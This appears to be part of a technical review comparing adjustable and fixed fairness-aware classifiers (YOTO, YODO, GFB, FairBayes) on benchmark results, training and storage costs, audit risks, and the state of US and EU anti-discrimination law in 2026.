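The inverted hypervolume results on CelebA are less one-sided. The quartiles of GFB's value minus YOTO's are −0.062, +0.014 and +0.015, and positive differences favor YOTO, so YOTO did slightly better in three of the five seeds. The mean difference of −0.096 favors GFB only because YOTO was worse by at least 0.46 in one seed. Sakata and Fukuchi conclude from the negative means that GFB avoids poor points more consistently than YOTO on every dataset, but on CelebA the median difference slightly favors YOTO.

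They also write that GFB beats FairBayes at every quartile of the inverted hypervolume, but on Adult FairBayes is better by 0.009 at the upper quartile. On COMPAS, GFB's mean lead over FairBayes in ordinary hypervolume is 0.057, but the median lead is only 0.002. EPO trailed GFB on CelebA in most seeds, but it must have beaten GFB by about 0.07 in one seed for the published mean and quartiles to be consistent.

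### Advantages that GFB and FairBayes had

Sakata and Fukuchi's study and the two earlier ones each tested the researchers' own method. Researchers usually know best how to tune a method they invented, so the proposed method performed well in all three. To their credit, Sakata and Fukuchi report two datasets on which a competitor had the higher hypervolume.

A more specific problem is that Sakata and Fukuchi used different rules to select models for different methods. A network changes with every pass through the data, and developers decide which version to keep by using validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. For GFB and FairBayes, Sakata and Fukuchi kept the version with the largest validation hypervolume, nearly the same measure they later reported. For YOTO they kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and for EPO the lowest weighted loss. They state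 no rule for FairBiNN.

The difference could be large. Ganesh and colleagues found that a small network's fairness varied about as much between passes as between separate runs. If the same is true of YOTO's hypervolume on CelebA, a version one standard deviation better than average would score 0.753 instead of 0.607 and would beat FairBayes. It is unknown how much of this gain would carry over to the test data.

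Sakata and Fukuchi explain that computing YOTO's hypervolume after every pass would require predictions for many values of λ. But in their design, λ affects only the small classifier at the end, so ResNet-18 could process each validation photograph once per pass, and only the classifier would need to run again for each λ.

YOTO's ten settings also depend on a binary search for λ, which relies on the gap falling steadily as λ rises. If the gap rises and falls, the search can miss a better λ. If the model cannot reach the smallest target gaps, several of the ten settings end up at the largest λ and produce the same point. FairBayes and GFB set their gaps directly, so they have neither problem.

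### Why the earlier studies found no shortfall

Taufiq and colleagues compared YOTO with fixed models that used the same penalty, and Han and colleagues did the same for YODO. Sakata and Fukuchi trained no such fixed models. Even if YOTO matched its fixed counterparts perfectly, it could still perform worse than methods that train differently.

EPO is the closest match to YOTO in the 2026 comparison, because both used the same prediction loss and the same smooth version of the gap. EPO's hypervolume was 0.07 to 0.17 higher on all four datasets, which suggests that training one model for all settings lowered YOTO's hypervolume. But EPO's inverted hypervolume was worse than YOTO's on every dataset except COMPAS, so EPO's settings included more bad points.

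Several differences between the studies could explain why YOTO did worse in 2026.

Too little capacity is an unlikely reason for the low scores of Sakata and Fukuchi's 2026 YOTO model on tables. Its multilayer network responded to λ, which should have made it more adaptable than Taufiq and colleagues' logistic regression. Limited capacity is a more plausible reason on photographs. Taufiq and colleagues adjusted all the fully connected layers of a small image network, whereas λ reached only the last two layers of the 2026 model, and ResNet-18 had to supply the same features for every setting. Sakata and Fukuchi note that a YOTO model typically needs to be about twice as wide as a fixed one, but they do not describe widening theirs.

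**The range of λ.** Both studies drew λ from the same distribution, but a given λ had a different effect in each. Sakata and Fukuchi replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to people whom the model already classifies well. If the model gives someone's true label a probability of 0.8, that person adds 0.223 to the cross-entropy but only 0.009 to the focal loss with the common focusing parameter of 2. The prediction loss shrinks while the fairness penalty does not, so the same λ gives fairness more relative weight, and favoring accuracy takes a smaller λ. Sakata and Fukuchi do not report their focusing parameter, so we don't know how much smaller.

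**Soft and hard gaps.** Both studies of YOTO evaluated the hard gap (the gap in actual decisions), so the choice of measure cannot explain why they disagree. During training, Sakata and Fukuchi used a steeper function of the raw output than Taufiq and colleagues, which should have brought the penalty closer to the hard gap. The difference between soft and hard gaps matters more for YODO, because its match with its fixed counterparts may not hold as well for the hard gap.

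Sakata and Fukuchi report training times for 100 passes through the data. On tables and photographs, Taufiq and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 passes, ending early if the validation loss stopped improving. A model that has to learn every trade-off might need the extra time, though YODO learned its whole line on Adult in two passes.

If one YOTO run in five goes badly wrong, as on CelebA, a study that trains the model once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Neither of the earlier studies measured how much the adjustable model's curve varied between seeds, so the variation seen in 2026 could have been present in either.

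The two studies of YOTO also agree more than their summaries suggest. On Adult, a quarter of the separately trained models beat Taufiq and colleagues' original confidence band for demographic parity, and Adult is also where YOTO fell most clearly behind FairBayes. Taufiq and colleagues' results on COMPAS are inconsistent. One appendix table puts 80% of the separately trained models beyond the band for equalized odds, which would mean YOTO did much worse than those models. But the accompanying text describes YOTO as better than most of its competitors, and another table, which uses a different kind of interval, gives 10%. The 80% may be a misprint, since their correction should have widened the band until it included the models used to calibrate it.

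The tasks also differed. On CelebA, Taufiq and colleagues predicted smiling, while Sakata and Fukuchi predicted the label "attractive", which is more common among women than men in the dataset. On COMPAS, one study compared Black defendants with everyone else, and the other compared white defendants with everyone else.

The most convincing explanations are the unequal selection rules and the variation between runs. Limited capacity is another possible explanation on photographs. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to train YOTO and the fixed models on the same network, select all of them by hypervolume, and repeat the runs.

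### Tables and photographs

YOTO had low hypervolumes on both kinds of data, but apparently for different reasons. On Adult and COMPAS, its inverted hypervolume was also far worse than FairBayes's, so some of its settings gave poor results. On CelebA, its inverted hypervolume was about 0.21 or lower in three of the five seeds, slightly better than GFB's. Low values on both measures are typical of a curve that covers only a short range.

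For example, suppose a method returned the same model at all ten settings, 75% of the way up the rescaled accuracy range and 40% of the way up the gap range. With reference points a ninth beyond the corners, it would have a hypervolume of 0.61 and an inverted hypervolume of 0.18, close to YOTO's typical results on CelebA. So YOTO may have given reasonable decisions on CelebA without offering users much choice. Both the limited reach of λ in the image network and the search for settings could have this effect.

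GFB's benefit over plain thresholds also depended on the data. On CelebA, its hypervolume was 0.094 higher than FairBayes's, with quartiles between 0.087 and 0.098. On Adult, the mean difference was 0.016, and FairBayes had the higher hypervolume in one seed. GFB can change all of ResNet-18's features when it trains on photographs, but on tables it can change only the layers after TARTE's fixed representation.

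This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that adjusting the thresholds of an accurate model is usually enough on tabular data. The results on COMPAS are less clear. Both fixed methods had a higher average hypervolume than FairBayes, but the dataset is small and FairBayes's results varied more there than on any other dataset. Fairness-aware training is more useful on photographs. At least one fixed method had a higher hypervolume than FairBayes on both image datasets, and so did GFB, which combines such training with adjustable thresholds.

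### Where YODO would rank

Sakata and Fukuchi left YODO out of their comparison, and Han and colleagues left out YOTO. The only test of YODO against thresholds is Han and colleagues' own coarse sweep, which doesn't represent FairBayes or GFB well. YODO's rank among the five methods of 2026 is therefore unknown.

YOTO's low scores don't show how well YODO would perform, because the two methods adapt in different ways. YODO mixes every weight in the network, including all the layers of ResNet-18, while the 2026 YOTO model adapted only its last two layers. Han and colleagues also trained YODO with trade-off weights between 0 and 1, so very large penalties did not dominate. But YODO depends on a single training run, so its results could vary between seeds as much as YOTO's did.

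A direct comparison would be easy to set up. Both papers include the task of predicting the "attractive" label on CelebA with sex as the sensitive attribute, and both start from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The published results aren't enough to compare the methods, because Sakata and Fukuchi's hypervolumes depend on the extreme results of their own five methods, and Han and colleagues report theirs only as plotted curves.

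## What each approach costs to train, store, run and check

The main practical argument for an adjustable model is that one training run replaces many. How much this saves depends on how many settings the developer needs and on what each setting costs apart from training. Suppose an organization wants K settings and expresses every cost in the same unit, such as money:

cost of fixed models = K × (T + M + V) + N × P

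cost of an adjustable model = T′ + M′ + K × (C + V) + N × P′

T measures the resources needed to train one fixed model, M to store it, and P to make one prediction with it. T′, M′ and P′ are the same measures for the adjustable model. C measures the resources needed to change the setting, V measures those needed to check accuracy and fairness at one setting, and N is the number of predictions.

The checks cost the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. The adjustable model is cheaper when

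K > (T′ + M′ + N × (P′ − P)) / (T + M − C)

If storage is cheap enough to ignore, predictions take equally long and changing the setting takes almost no time, one adjustable model takes less time overall than K fixed models when K > T′/T. Here K is the number of settings needed, T′ is the time to train the adjustable model and T is the time to train one fixed model. An adjustable model that takes 36% longer to train than a fixed one therefore saves time once two or more settings are needed.

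### Measured training times

In each of these comparisons, the adjustable model took less than twice as long to train as one fixed model:

| Adjustable model and data | One fixed model | Adjustable model | T′/T | Fixed models replaced | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODO, ACS Employment | 3.53 s | 4.25 s | 1.20 | 100 | 83 times |
| YOTO, average of four datasets | 100 min | 105 min | 1.05 | 40 | 38 times |
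| Hypernetwork (weighted sum), Adult | 0.9 min | 1.1 min | 1.22 | 10 | 8 times |
| GFB against FairBiNN, CelebA | 2,240 s | 2,980 s | 1.33 | 10 | 8 times |

The first row corrects an error in the abstract of the YODO paper, which gives 3.53 seconds for YODO and 425 seconds for 100 fixed models, making YODO 120 times faster. The paper's table of running times lists 3.53 seconds for one fixed model and 4.25 for YODO, so the abstract has the two swapped. A hundred fixed models would take 353 seconds, making YODO about 83 times faster. YODO took between 20% (ACS Employment) and 55% (ACS Income) longer to train than one fixed model, and 36% longer on average over four tabular datasets.

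The saving is the number of fixed models divided by T′/T. Since T′/T is always close to 1, the saving depends mostly on how many fixed models the researchers chose to count. Han and colleagues compared YODO with 20 fixed models, which would make the saving on ACS Employment 17 times. Navon and colleagues describe their hypernetworks as 10 to 50 times faster, but they compared them with up to 40 fixed models. On Adult, their hypernetwork took 1.1 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for ten fixed models.

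A developer willing to choose at random between two fixed models needs only two training runs to get a whole range of compromises between accuracy and fairness. An adjustable model that takes 1.2 times as long to train as one fixed model (T′/T = 1.2) reduces training time by only 40% compared with training those two.

Training times are not comparable between studies. Training one fixed model on Adult took 0.42 seconds in Han and colleagues' experiments, 0.9 minutes in Navon and colleagues' and 4 minutes in Taufiq and colleagues'. The three studies used different networks and hardware, and the number of passes through the data ranged from two to a maximum of 1,000.

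### Changing the setting

Sakata and Fukuchi timed five methods on the same hardware, with 100 passes through the data for each:

| Method | Training, CelebA | Training, Adult | New setting, CelebA | New setting, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (fixed) | 4,580 s | 115 s | train again | train again |
| FairBiNN (fixed) | 2,240 s | 102 s | train again | train again |
| YOTO | 1,770 s | 79 s | 0 | 0 |
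| FairBayes | 1,780 s | 75 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| GFB | 2,980 s | 107 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |

GFB takes longer to train than FairBayes because it optimizes on two levels, but one GFB model takes less time to train than one EPO model. For ten settings on CelebA, FairBiNN needs 6.2 hours of training and GFB needs 50 minutes. On Adult, FairBiNN needs 17 minutes and GFB needs less than two.

YOTO's zero is correct only for a user who already knows which λ to enter. To reach a chosen gap, Sakata and Fukuchi had to search for λ, and each step requires new predictions for a held-out sample. YOTO took about 5 seconds to make predictions for the CelebA test set. With a held-out sample of that size, a ten-step search would take about 50 seconds, which is a thousand times as long as finding new thresholds but only 3% of YOTO's training time.

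Some threshold methods are slower. The randomized thresholds that Taufiq and colleagues tested require a separate optimization for each permitted gap, which took about 10 minutes on CelebA and 30 on the Jigsaw comments. For 40 settings on CelebA, the total including training was 470 minutes, compared with 90 for YOTO. Taufiq and colleagues conclude that YOTO takes about as much time as training a model and post-processing it, or less. However, FairBayes's total time on CelebA is almost identical to YOTO's, so YOTO does not always take less.

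### Storage and predictions

The version of ResNet-18 that Navon and colleagues used has 11.4 million weights. At four bytes each, one copy takes 46 megabytes, and storing 20 settings takes:

| Approach | Weights stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fixed models | 228 million | 912 MB |
| YODO, or two fixed models and a coin | 22.8 million | 91 MB |
| One model with 20 pairs of thresholds | 11.4 million | 46 MB |

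The last row assumes both groups share one network; separate networks would double the figure. YODO takes less space than separate fixed models once there are three or more settings. An organization that settles permanently on one position can also delete the two original sets of weights.

YOTO's extra storage depends on the design. For the Jigsaw comments, Taufiq and colleagues added only about 3,000 numbers to BERT, which has roughly 110 million. A hypernetwork that computed each weight of ResNet-18 separately from 100 features would need more than a billion weights. Navon and colleagues instead used a hypernetwork that generates the weights in chunks. It matched or exceeded the hypervolume of five separate ResNet-18 models with about a fiftieth as many trainable weights, fewer than a single ResNet-18 has. This saves only storage, because the computer must still hold all 11.4 million generated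 weights in memory to make a prediction.

Most methods need a similar amount of computation to run once the user has chosen a setting. Sakata and Fukuchi write that GFB makes predictions faster than YOTO, but their times cover ten settings for GFB and one for YOTO. On CelebA, GFB took 5.55 seconds for all ten because it computes each score once and compares it with ten thresholds. YOTO took 5.03 seconds for one setting and would take about 50 for ten if it ran the whole network each time. GFB's speed advantage matters for testing many settings, but not for an organization that uses one at a time.

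YODO is slower if the setting changes from person to person. In a fully connected network, mixing the weights takes about as many multiplications as scoring one person, so mixing them again for each person roughly doubles the work. The computer also can't score people with different settings in one batch.

### Tuning and wider networks

The times so far leave out tuning, the trial runs in which a developer chooses such things as the step size of the weight updates. Suppose this takes H runs. A developer who tunes the fixed models at a single λ and reuses the result needs H + K − 1 runs in total, because one of the trial runs already provides one of the K models. The adjustable model needs H runs of its own, each longer by the factor T′/T. It is therefore cheaper only if

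K > 1 + H × (T′/T − 1)

With ten trial runs and YODO's average ratio of 1.36, the break-even point moves from two settings to five.

Navon and colleagues tuned their fixed models in this way, at one preference, and tried three step sizes on the fairness datasets. If that preference was one of the ten they used later, the fixed models took 12 runs and 10.8 minutes on Adult. Three runs of the hypernetwork took 3.3 minutes, so it was about 3 times faster with tuning included, down from 8 times without it. It would still be 8 times faster if every fixed model needed its own tuning.

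YODO also requires tuning λ_max, for which Han and colleagues tried nine values. On ACS Income, nine YODO runs take 55 seconds and 20 fixed models take 79, so including this tuning reduces YODO's speedup from 13 times to 1.4 times.

Choosing the best version of an adjustable model can also take a long time. Sakata and Fukuchi compared versions of GFB by their hypervolume over 50 tolerances. Training YOTO for 100 passes through CelebA takes half an hour, but making the same comparison after each pass would take about 7 hours if the validation set were as large as the test set. Reusing ResNet-18's features for all 50 settings would save most of those 7 hours.

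A YOTO model may also have to be about twice as wide as a fixed one. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so training could take up to four times as long. The adjustable model would then take less time to train than separate fixed models only if five or more settings were needed.

The wider network would also make every later prediction slower. On CelebA, if training one YOTO model took four times as long as measured, it would still take 15,000 seconds less than training ten FairBiNN models. But predictions for the test set would take 20 seconds instead of 5, so the extra prediction time would cancel out that saving after about a thousand sets of that size. A system that processes photographs all day could reach that point quickly.

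### Checking every setting

Each setting of an adjustable model is a different classifier, so the developer has to check its accuracy and fairness gap on held-out data, just as for a separate fixed model. This takes little computing time (about 5 seconds per setting on CelebA), but the data can be expensive because it must include each person's group and usually the true label.

The developer can use the same people to check all the settings, but needs more of them to keep the same confidence. With K settings there are K chances of an unlucky sample, so each check has to use a K-th of the accepted probability of error. To measure the demographic parity gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality then requires:

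| Settings checked | People needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,506 |
| 10 | 5,348 |
| 100 | 7,190 |

Checking a hundred settings takes only about twice as many people as checking one, but by this conservative inequality, even one setting requires more people than COMPAS contains. Less conservative methods need fewer. Taufiq and colleagues obtained informative confidence bands from as few as 500 held-out people on COMPAS and 1,000 on their other datasets.

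The table covers only settings chosen in advance. If users can move YODO to any position on its line, they can pick one that nobody has checked, and the gap there may not lie between the gaps at the neighbouring positions.

Group thresholds are easier to check because a sample of 3,506 people from each group is enough to measure the parity gap to within 5 points for every possible pair of thresholds, including pairs the developer chose using that sample. The share of a group that scores above a threshold can only fall as the threshold rises, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can bound the error at all thresholds at once, with the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold. This does not extend to accuracy, which also depends on the labels.

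Threshold methods need a held-out sample to choose the thresholds, and that sample is not available for training. Taufiq and colleagues list the same limitation for their own method, which needs separate data for its confidence band. The two fixed models that correct the band raise the total time from 105 to about 305 minutes and reduce the saving from 38-fold to 13-fold, which still meets the "at least 10-fold" reduction they promise in their introduction.

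### When the saving matters

Taufiq and colleagues' average of 105 minutes hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | 40 fixed models | One YOTO model |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| Adult | 2.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| CelebA | 53 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Jigsaw comments | 207 hours | 5.3 hours |

For small tabular models, even a large ratio between training times can amount to only a few seconds. Han and colleagues' 20 fixed models on Adult would take 8.4 seconds to train, and YODO takes 0.58. Checking can also take so long that the difference in training time matters little. If someone spends one minute reviewing each of 100 settings on ACS Employment, training and review take 106 minutes with fixed models and 100 with YODO. With the same review of 40 settings on the Jigsaw comments, fixed models would still take about 35 times as long as YOTO.

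Fixed models can also train in parallel. With 40 processors, all 40 Jigsaw models would be ready in about five hours, which is about as long as the single YOTO model takes. Together they would still use 39 times as much processor time, so an adjustable model would be cheaper to train but no faster.

A model's size matters only to the extent that the developer has to retrain it. On the Jigsaw comments, Han and colleagues trained only a small network on top of BERT's representations. A developer can store those representations and train another small network for each λ without running BERT again. Each of Taufiq and colleagues' runs on the same comments took more than five hours.

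Retraining is most expensive when the whole of a large model has to change after release. Sakata and Fukuchi give the hypothetical example of a company whose large language model no longer complies after a regulator tightens its fairness guidelines. The company needs only two settings, so the ratio of total costs is modest, but it may not be able to afford the second training run. The largest models with reported training times in these four studies are ResNet-18 and BERT, so the timings do not show whether T′/T stays close to 1 for a large language model.

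## Who chooses the setting, and what a change of setting does to people

An easily changed setting is useful only to someone who has a reason to change it. Papers on adjustable models give four reasons: stakes differ between decisions, rules differ between places, rules change after deployment, and people often cannot say which compromise they want until they see the options.

These papers mostly leave the choice to whoever runs the system. Sakata and Fukuchi want administrators to adjust the balance "according to their operational needs", and Han and colleagues have practitioners and end-users in mind. Neither proposal gives applicants, defendants or patients a say, even though a lender that shifts the balance toward accuracy profits at the expense of the applicants it refuses.

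### Stakes that differ between decisions

Han and colleagues write that the stakes of a single task can vary between individuals, and that people put accuracy before fairness when the stakes are high. Their evidence is a survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. Participants chose the most ethically desirable of three invented algorithms:

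| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Errors among 100 women and 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% | 12 |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% | 18 |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% | 28 |

Participants favoured accuracy more strongly for predicting skin cancer than for predicting the severity of flu, and more strongly for decisions about jail time than about bail.

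This is weaker support than Han and colleagues need, because the stakes differed between tasks, not between people within a task. A hospital would have separate models for cancer and flu anyway, and could fix each at its own compromise between accuracy and fairness. Bail and jail time are a better example, since a court might use one risk score for both.

In the survey, unfairness was a difference in accuracy between the sexes, whereas YODO mainly targets a difference in rates of positive decisions. The equal algorithm is worse for both women and men than the most accurate one, so someone can prefer the most accurate one without making women worse off. Only the middle algorithm involves a trade-off between the sexes, in which women gain one point and men lose seven.

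Srivastava and colleagues recruited their participants online. Of these, 81% were aged 40 or under and 74% were liberal. The researchers acknowledge that people might answer differently if the algorithm could affect them personally.

Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment addresses a different choice, which fairness measure to use. In each of two scenarios, 100 participants compared pairs of equally accurate algorithms and picked the more discriminatory one, up to 20 times. Demographic parity best matched the choices of 80% of participants for crime prediction and 73% for skin cancer. The researchers had expected equal error rates to be the best match for crime prediction and equal accuracy for skin cancer. The skin cancer result looks less secure, because only 9 of 20 participants made choices that matched demographic parity when the screen displayed the disparity under each measure.

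The setting determines how much weight the fairness measure gets, but not which measure is used. Han and colleagues argue for favoring accuracy in cancer prediction because prioritizing fairness could mean missing more cancers. Demographic parity does carry that risk, since it calls for equal rates of diagnosis even where the disease is more common in one group. An equal opportunity penalty compares the share of cancers detected in each group, so changing the measure may help more than changing the setting.

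### Rules that differ between places

Han and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison of fairness in employment contracts in Germany and North America as evidence of differences between places. This comparison is at best indirect evidence about gaps between groups in a classifier's decisions.

US credit law is a better example. Disparate-impact liability covers practices that disadvantage a group without adequate justification, even unintentionally. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, removed it from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), the liability remains for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other credit in states whose laws recognize it. A national lender can therefore face a disparate-impact claim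 over a mortgage in any state, but over a car loan only in some.

Even so, these laws determine whether a lender has to justify a gap, but they do not set a tolerance that the lender could enter into FairBayes. If a lender wants one policy where liability exists and another where it does not, it needs two settings, which two fixed models would provide.

A setting also doesn't guarantee the same gap everywhere. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for every group. By the formula for equalized odds given earlier, its demographic parity gap is 70% of the difference in base rates. The gap is therefore 3.5 points in a region where base rates differ by 5 points, and 14 points in a region where they differ by 20. The same model at the same setting would meet a 10-point limit in the first region but exceed it in the second.

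Taufiq and colleagues make a similar argument against a uniform fairness limit, using two imagined communities, one with equal crime rates across racial groups and one where history has made them unequal. They would choose the requirement for each dataset from its own trade-off curve. But this tends to set the loosest standard where disparities are deepest. If the labels are biased, the curve will also overstate how much accuracy is lost by making the classifier fairer.

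### Rules that change after deployment

Sakata and Fukuchi give a hypothetical example of a regulator that tightens its guidelines. The real case of Regulation B suggests that such changes can be rare. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the regulation's standard for disparate impact, the "effects test", dates to 1977 and remained largely unchanged until 2026.

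The actual change also loosened the rule, whereas the hypothetical one tightened it, so a lender with a small gap did not have to do anything. A lender that wanted a new compromise between accuracy and fairness had 90 days from the rule's publication on April 22 until it took effect on July 21. Training 40 fixed models on the Jigsaw comments, the slowest such job that Taufiq and colleagues timed, took less than nine days.

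The stricter rule could still return. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and two companies sued the CFPB in May, that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and that an appeal is likely. Two more organizations filed a separate suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But California's legislature passed a bill to step up the state's enforcement of antidiscrimination law in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

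This uncertainty gives a lender some reason to keep several compromises available, at least if its model is too expensive to retrain.

### Choosing after seeing the options

In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues trained hypernetworks to show stakeholders the full range of compromises between accuracy and fairness. They started with a classifier that correctly labeled 90.4% of posts by white authors and 84.5% of posts by African American authors. It would be hard to say in advance how much overall accuracy to give up to close that 5.9-point gap, because the answer depends on which trade-offs are possible with the data.

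Gupta and colleagues assert that stakeholders may not know their preferences beforehand, but do not test this claim. One participant in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment did write that choosing an algorithm "was more difficult than I first thought".

This is probably the most convincing of the four reasons, but it applies only before deployment. The organization needs an adjustable model while the stakeholders compare the options. Once they have chosen one, it can fix that setting and use an ordinary model.

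The developer still influences the choice by deciding which options exist. A YODO model with a low λ_max may offer no setting with a gap below 3 points, and stakeholders who see only its curve could mistake that limit for a property of the data.

### What happens to the people classified

Consider an invented lender whose adjustable model has these approval rates:

| Setting | Group 1 | Group 0 | Demographic parity gap |
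|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy end | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Fairness end | 28% | 28% | 0 |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, moving from the accuracy end to the fairness end eliminates the parity gap by cutting approvals by 220 in group 1 and 20 in group 0. Approving 40% of each group would also eliminate the gap, with 240 more approvals in total. Because the gap is zero in both cases, whoever chooses the setting should also look at each group's approval rate.

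Net figures also don't show how many decisions change within a group. The net loss of 20 approvals in group 0 could mean that 20 people lose approval, or that 120 lose it and 100 others gain it. An applicant with the same income, debts and history could get a different answer in April than in March because someone changed the setting.

An adjustable model makes it easier to trace how a change of setting affects people. Han and colleagues suggest following one person's score as the setting changes, as a form of explanation. With separately trained fixed models, some of the difference between that person's scores could come from chance in training.

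### A different setting for each person

If stakes vary between individuals, the obvious next step is to choose a setting for each person. Suppose the lender uses one end of the line for group 1 and the other for group 0:

| Setting for group 1 | Setting for group 0 | Approval rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy end | Fairness end | 50% and 28% | 22 points |
| Fairness end | Accuracy end | 28% and 30% | 2 points |

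The first combination has a larger gap than either end alone. An auditor who tested both ends on the whole population would measure gaps of 20 points and zero, and might wrongly conclude that every mixture's gap lies between those two values.

The lender does not have to choose settings by group for this problem to arise. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of groups 1 and 0 that get the fairness end. If approval rates at each end do not depend on who gets which setting, then in percentage points

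gap = | 20 − 22q₁ + 2q₀ |

Suppose the lender considers large loans high-stakes and uses the accuracy end for them. If 80% of applicants in group 1 and 30% in group 0 want large loans, then 20% of group 1 and 70% of group 0 get the fairness end (q₁ = 0.2, q₀ = 0.7), and the gap is 17 points. With groups of equal size, that is 45% of all applicants. Using the fairness end for 45% of each group instead would reduce the gap to 11 points.

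A published fairness figure holds only for a population that gets a single setting. If people get different settings, the auditor needs to know how the settings are distributed within each group and whether the people who get each setting are typical of their group. Individual settings also remove one advantage of adjustable models over choosing at random between two fixed models, because two applicants with identical features can again get different answers.

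### Passing an audit at one setting and operating at another

The same flexibility makes it easy to cheat. The lender could show an auditor the fairness end, with its gap of zero, and then return to the accuracy end. An organization with two fixed models could do this too, but it would have to replace one with the other. With YODO, it only has to change α, without changing the stored weights.

An operator who can change the setting after seeing a person's result has even more room for abuse. Suppose 20% of group 0 would be approved at both ends of the range. The operator could use the less favourable end for each member of group 0 and the accuracy end for everyone in group 1, approving 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a gap of 30 points.

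Han and colleagues recognize that a model deployed with both sets of weights could make biased decisions in a region that regulates fairness. As a safeguard, they blend the two sets before deployment, so the operator receives one ordinary network and cannot adjust the trade-off.

Blending two sets of weights protects against an operator who has only the merged weights, because nobody can recover the original pair from them. For example, a merged weight of 1.7 at α = 0.3 could come from 2.0 and 1.0 or from 1.4 and 2.4. But a developer who keeps both sets can still send out a different blend after the audit, so the auditor would also have to check that the network in use is the one that passed.

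The setting in FairBayes and GFB is a pair of thresholds, with no second set of weights to merge. An operator can change the thresholds in seconds, so an auditor would need records of the scores and thresholds used in actual decisions.

Checking live decisions works for any method. By Hoeffding's inequality, 877 decisions from each group are enough to measure the demographic parity gap to within 10 points with 95% confidence, which would distinguish between the settings at the two ends of the lender's range. The sample has to come from the operator's complete records, since a sample the operator selects proves little. Equal opportunity is harder to check this way because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

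### The law in late 2026

The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, part of the Civil Rights Act, forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, a US employer cannot use FairBayes or GFB with thresholds that depend on sex or race.

YOTO and YODO apply the same rule to everyone at a given setting, so they don't use different cutoffs for different groups. It is less clear whether a fairness penalty in training amounts to altering test results on the basis of group. The section does not mention training, but it also makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice.

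The CFPB says the law still prohibits intentional discrimination in credit, which makes openly sex-specific thresholds risky for lenders. According to its page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which aim to help disadvantaged borrowers. The regulation also limits what protected information lenders can collect about applicants, although it requires them to collect some for monitoring. A lender may therefore lack the group data that YODO needs for training.

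Section 2000e–2 contains no general duty to search for a less discriminatory model, but an employer can lose a disparate-impact case if the person suing demonstrates an alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it. An adjustable model produces a list of possible alternatives. If one setting has a smaller gap between groups at the same accuracy, the employer will find it difficult to explain why it uses another. This could discourage employers from drawing the trade-off curve at all. The same section does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance between groups, so it creates no duty to reach parity.

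Federal guidelines on employee selection, which four agencies adopted jointly according to the eCFR, come closer to a duty to look for alternatives, with a section on considering suitable alternative procedures. Their four-fifths rule generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender's approval rates were hiring rates, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher would be 60% at the accuracy end, 100% at the fairness end and 56% in the worst mixture.

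By October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw these guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Withdrawing them would not change the statute.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, so race-specific thresholds are hard to defend outside its exception for positive action. The directive also bans neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It does not explicitly require a search for a fairer model, but an equally accurate setting with a smaller gap between groups would weaken a claim that the current one is necessary.

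EU data protection law generally prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, but it does not give data on sex the same special protection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias. This permission suits YODO, which needs data on group membership only during training, better than thresholds that need those data for every decision.
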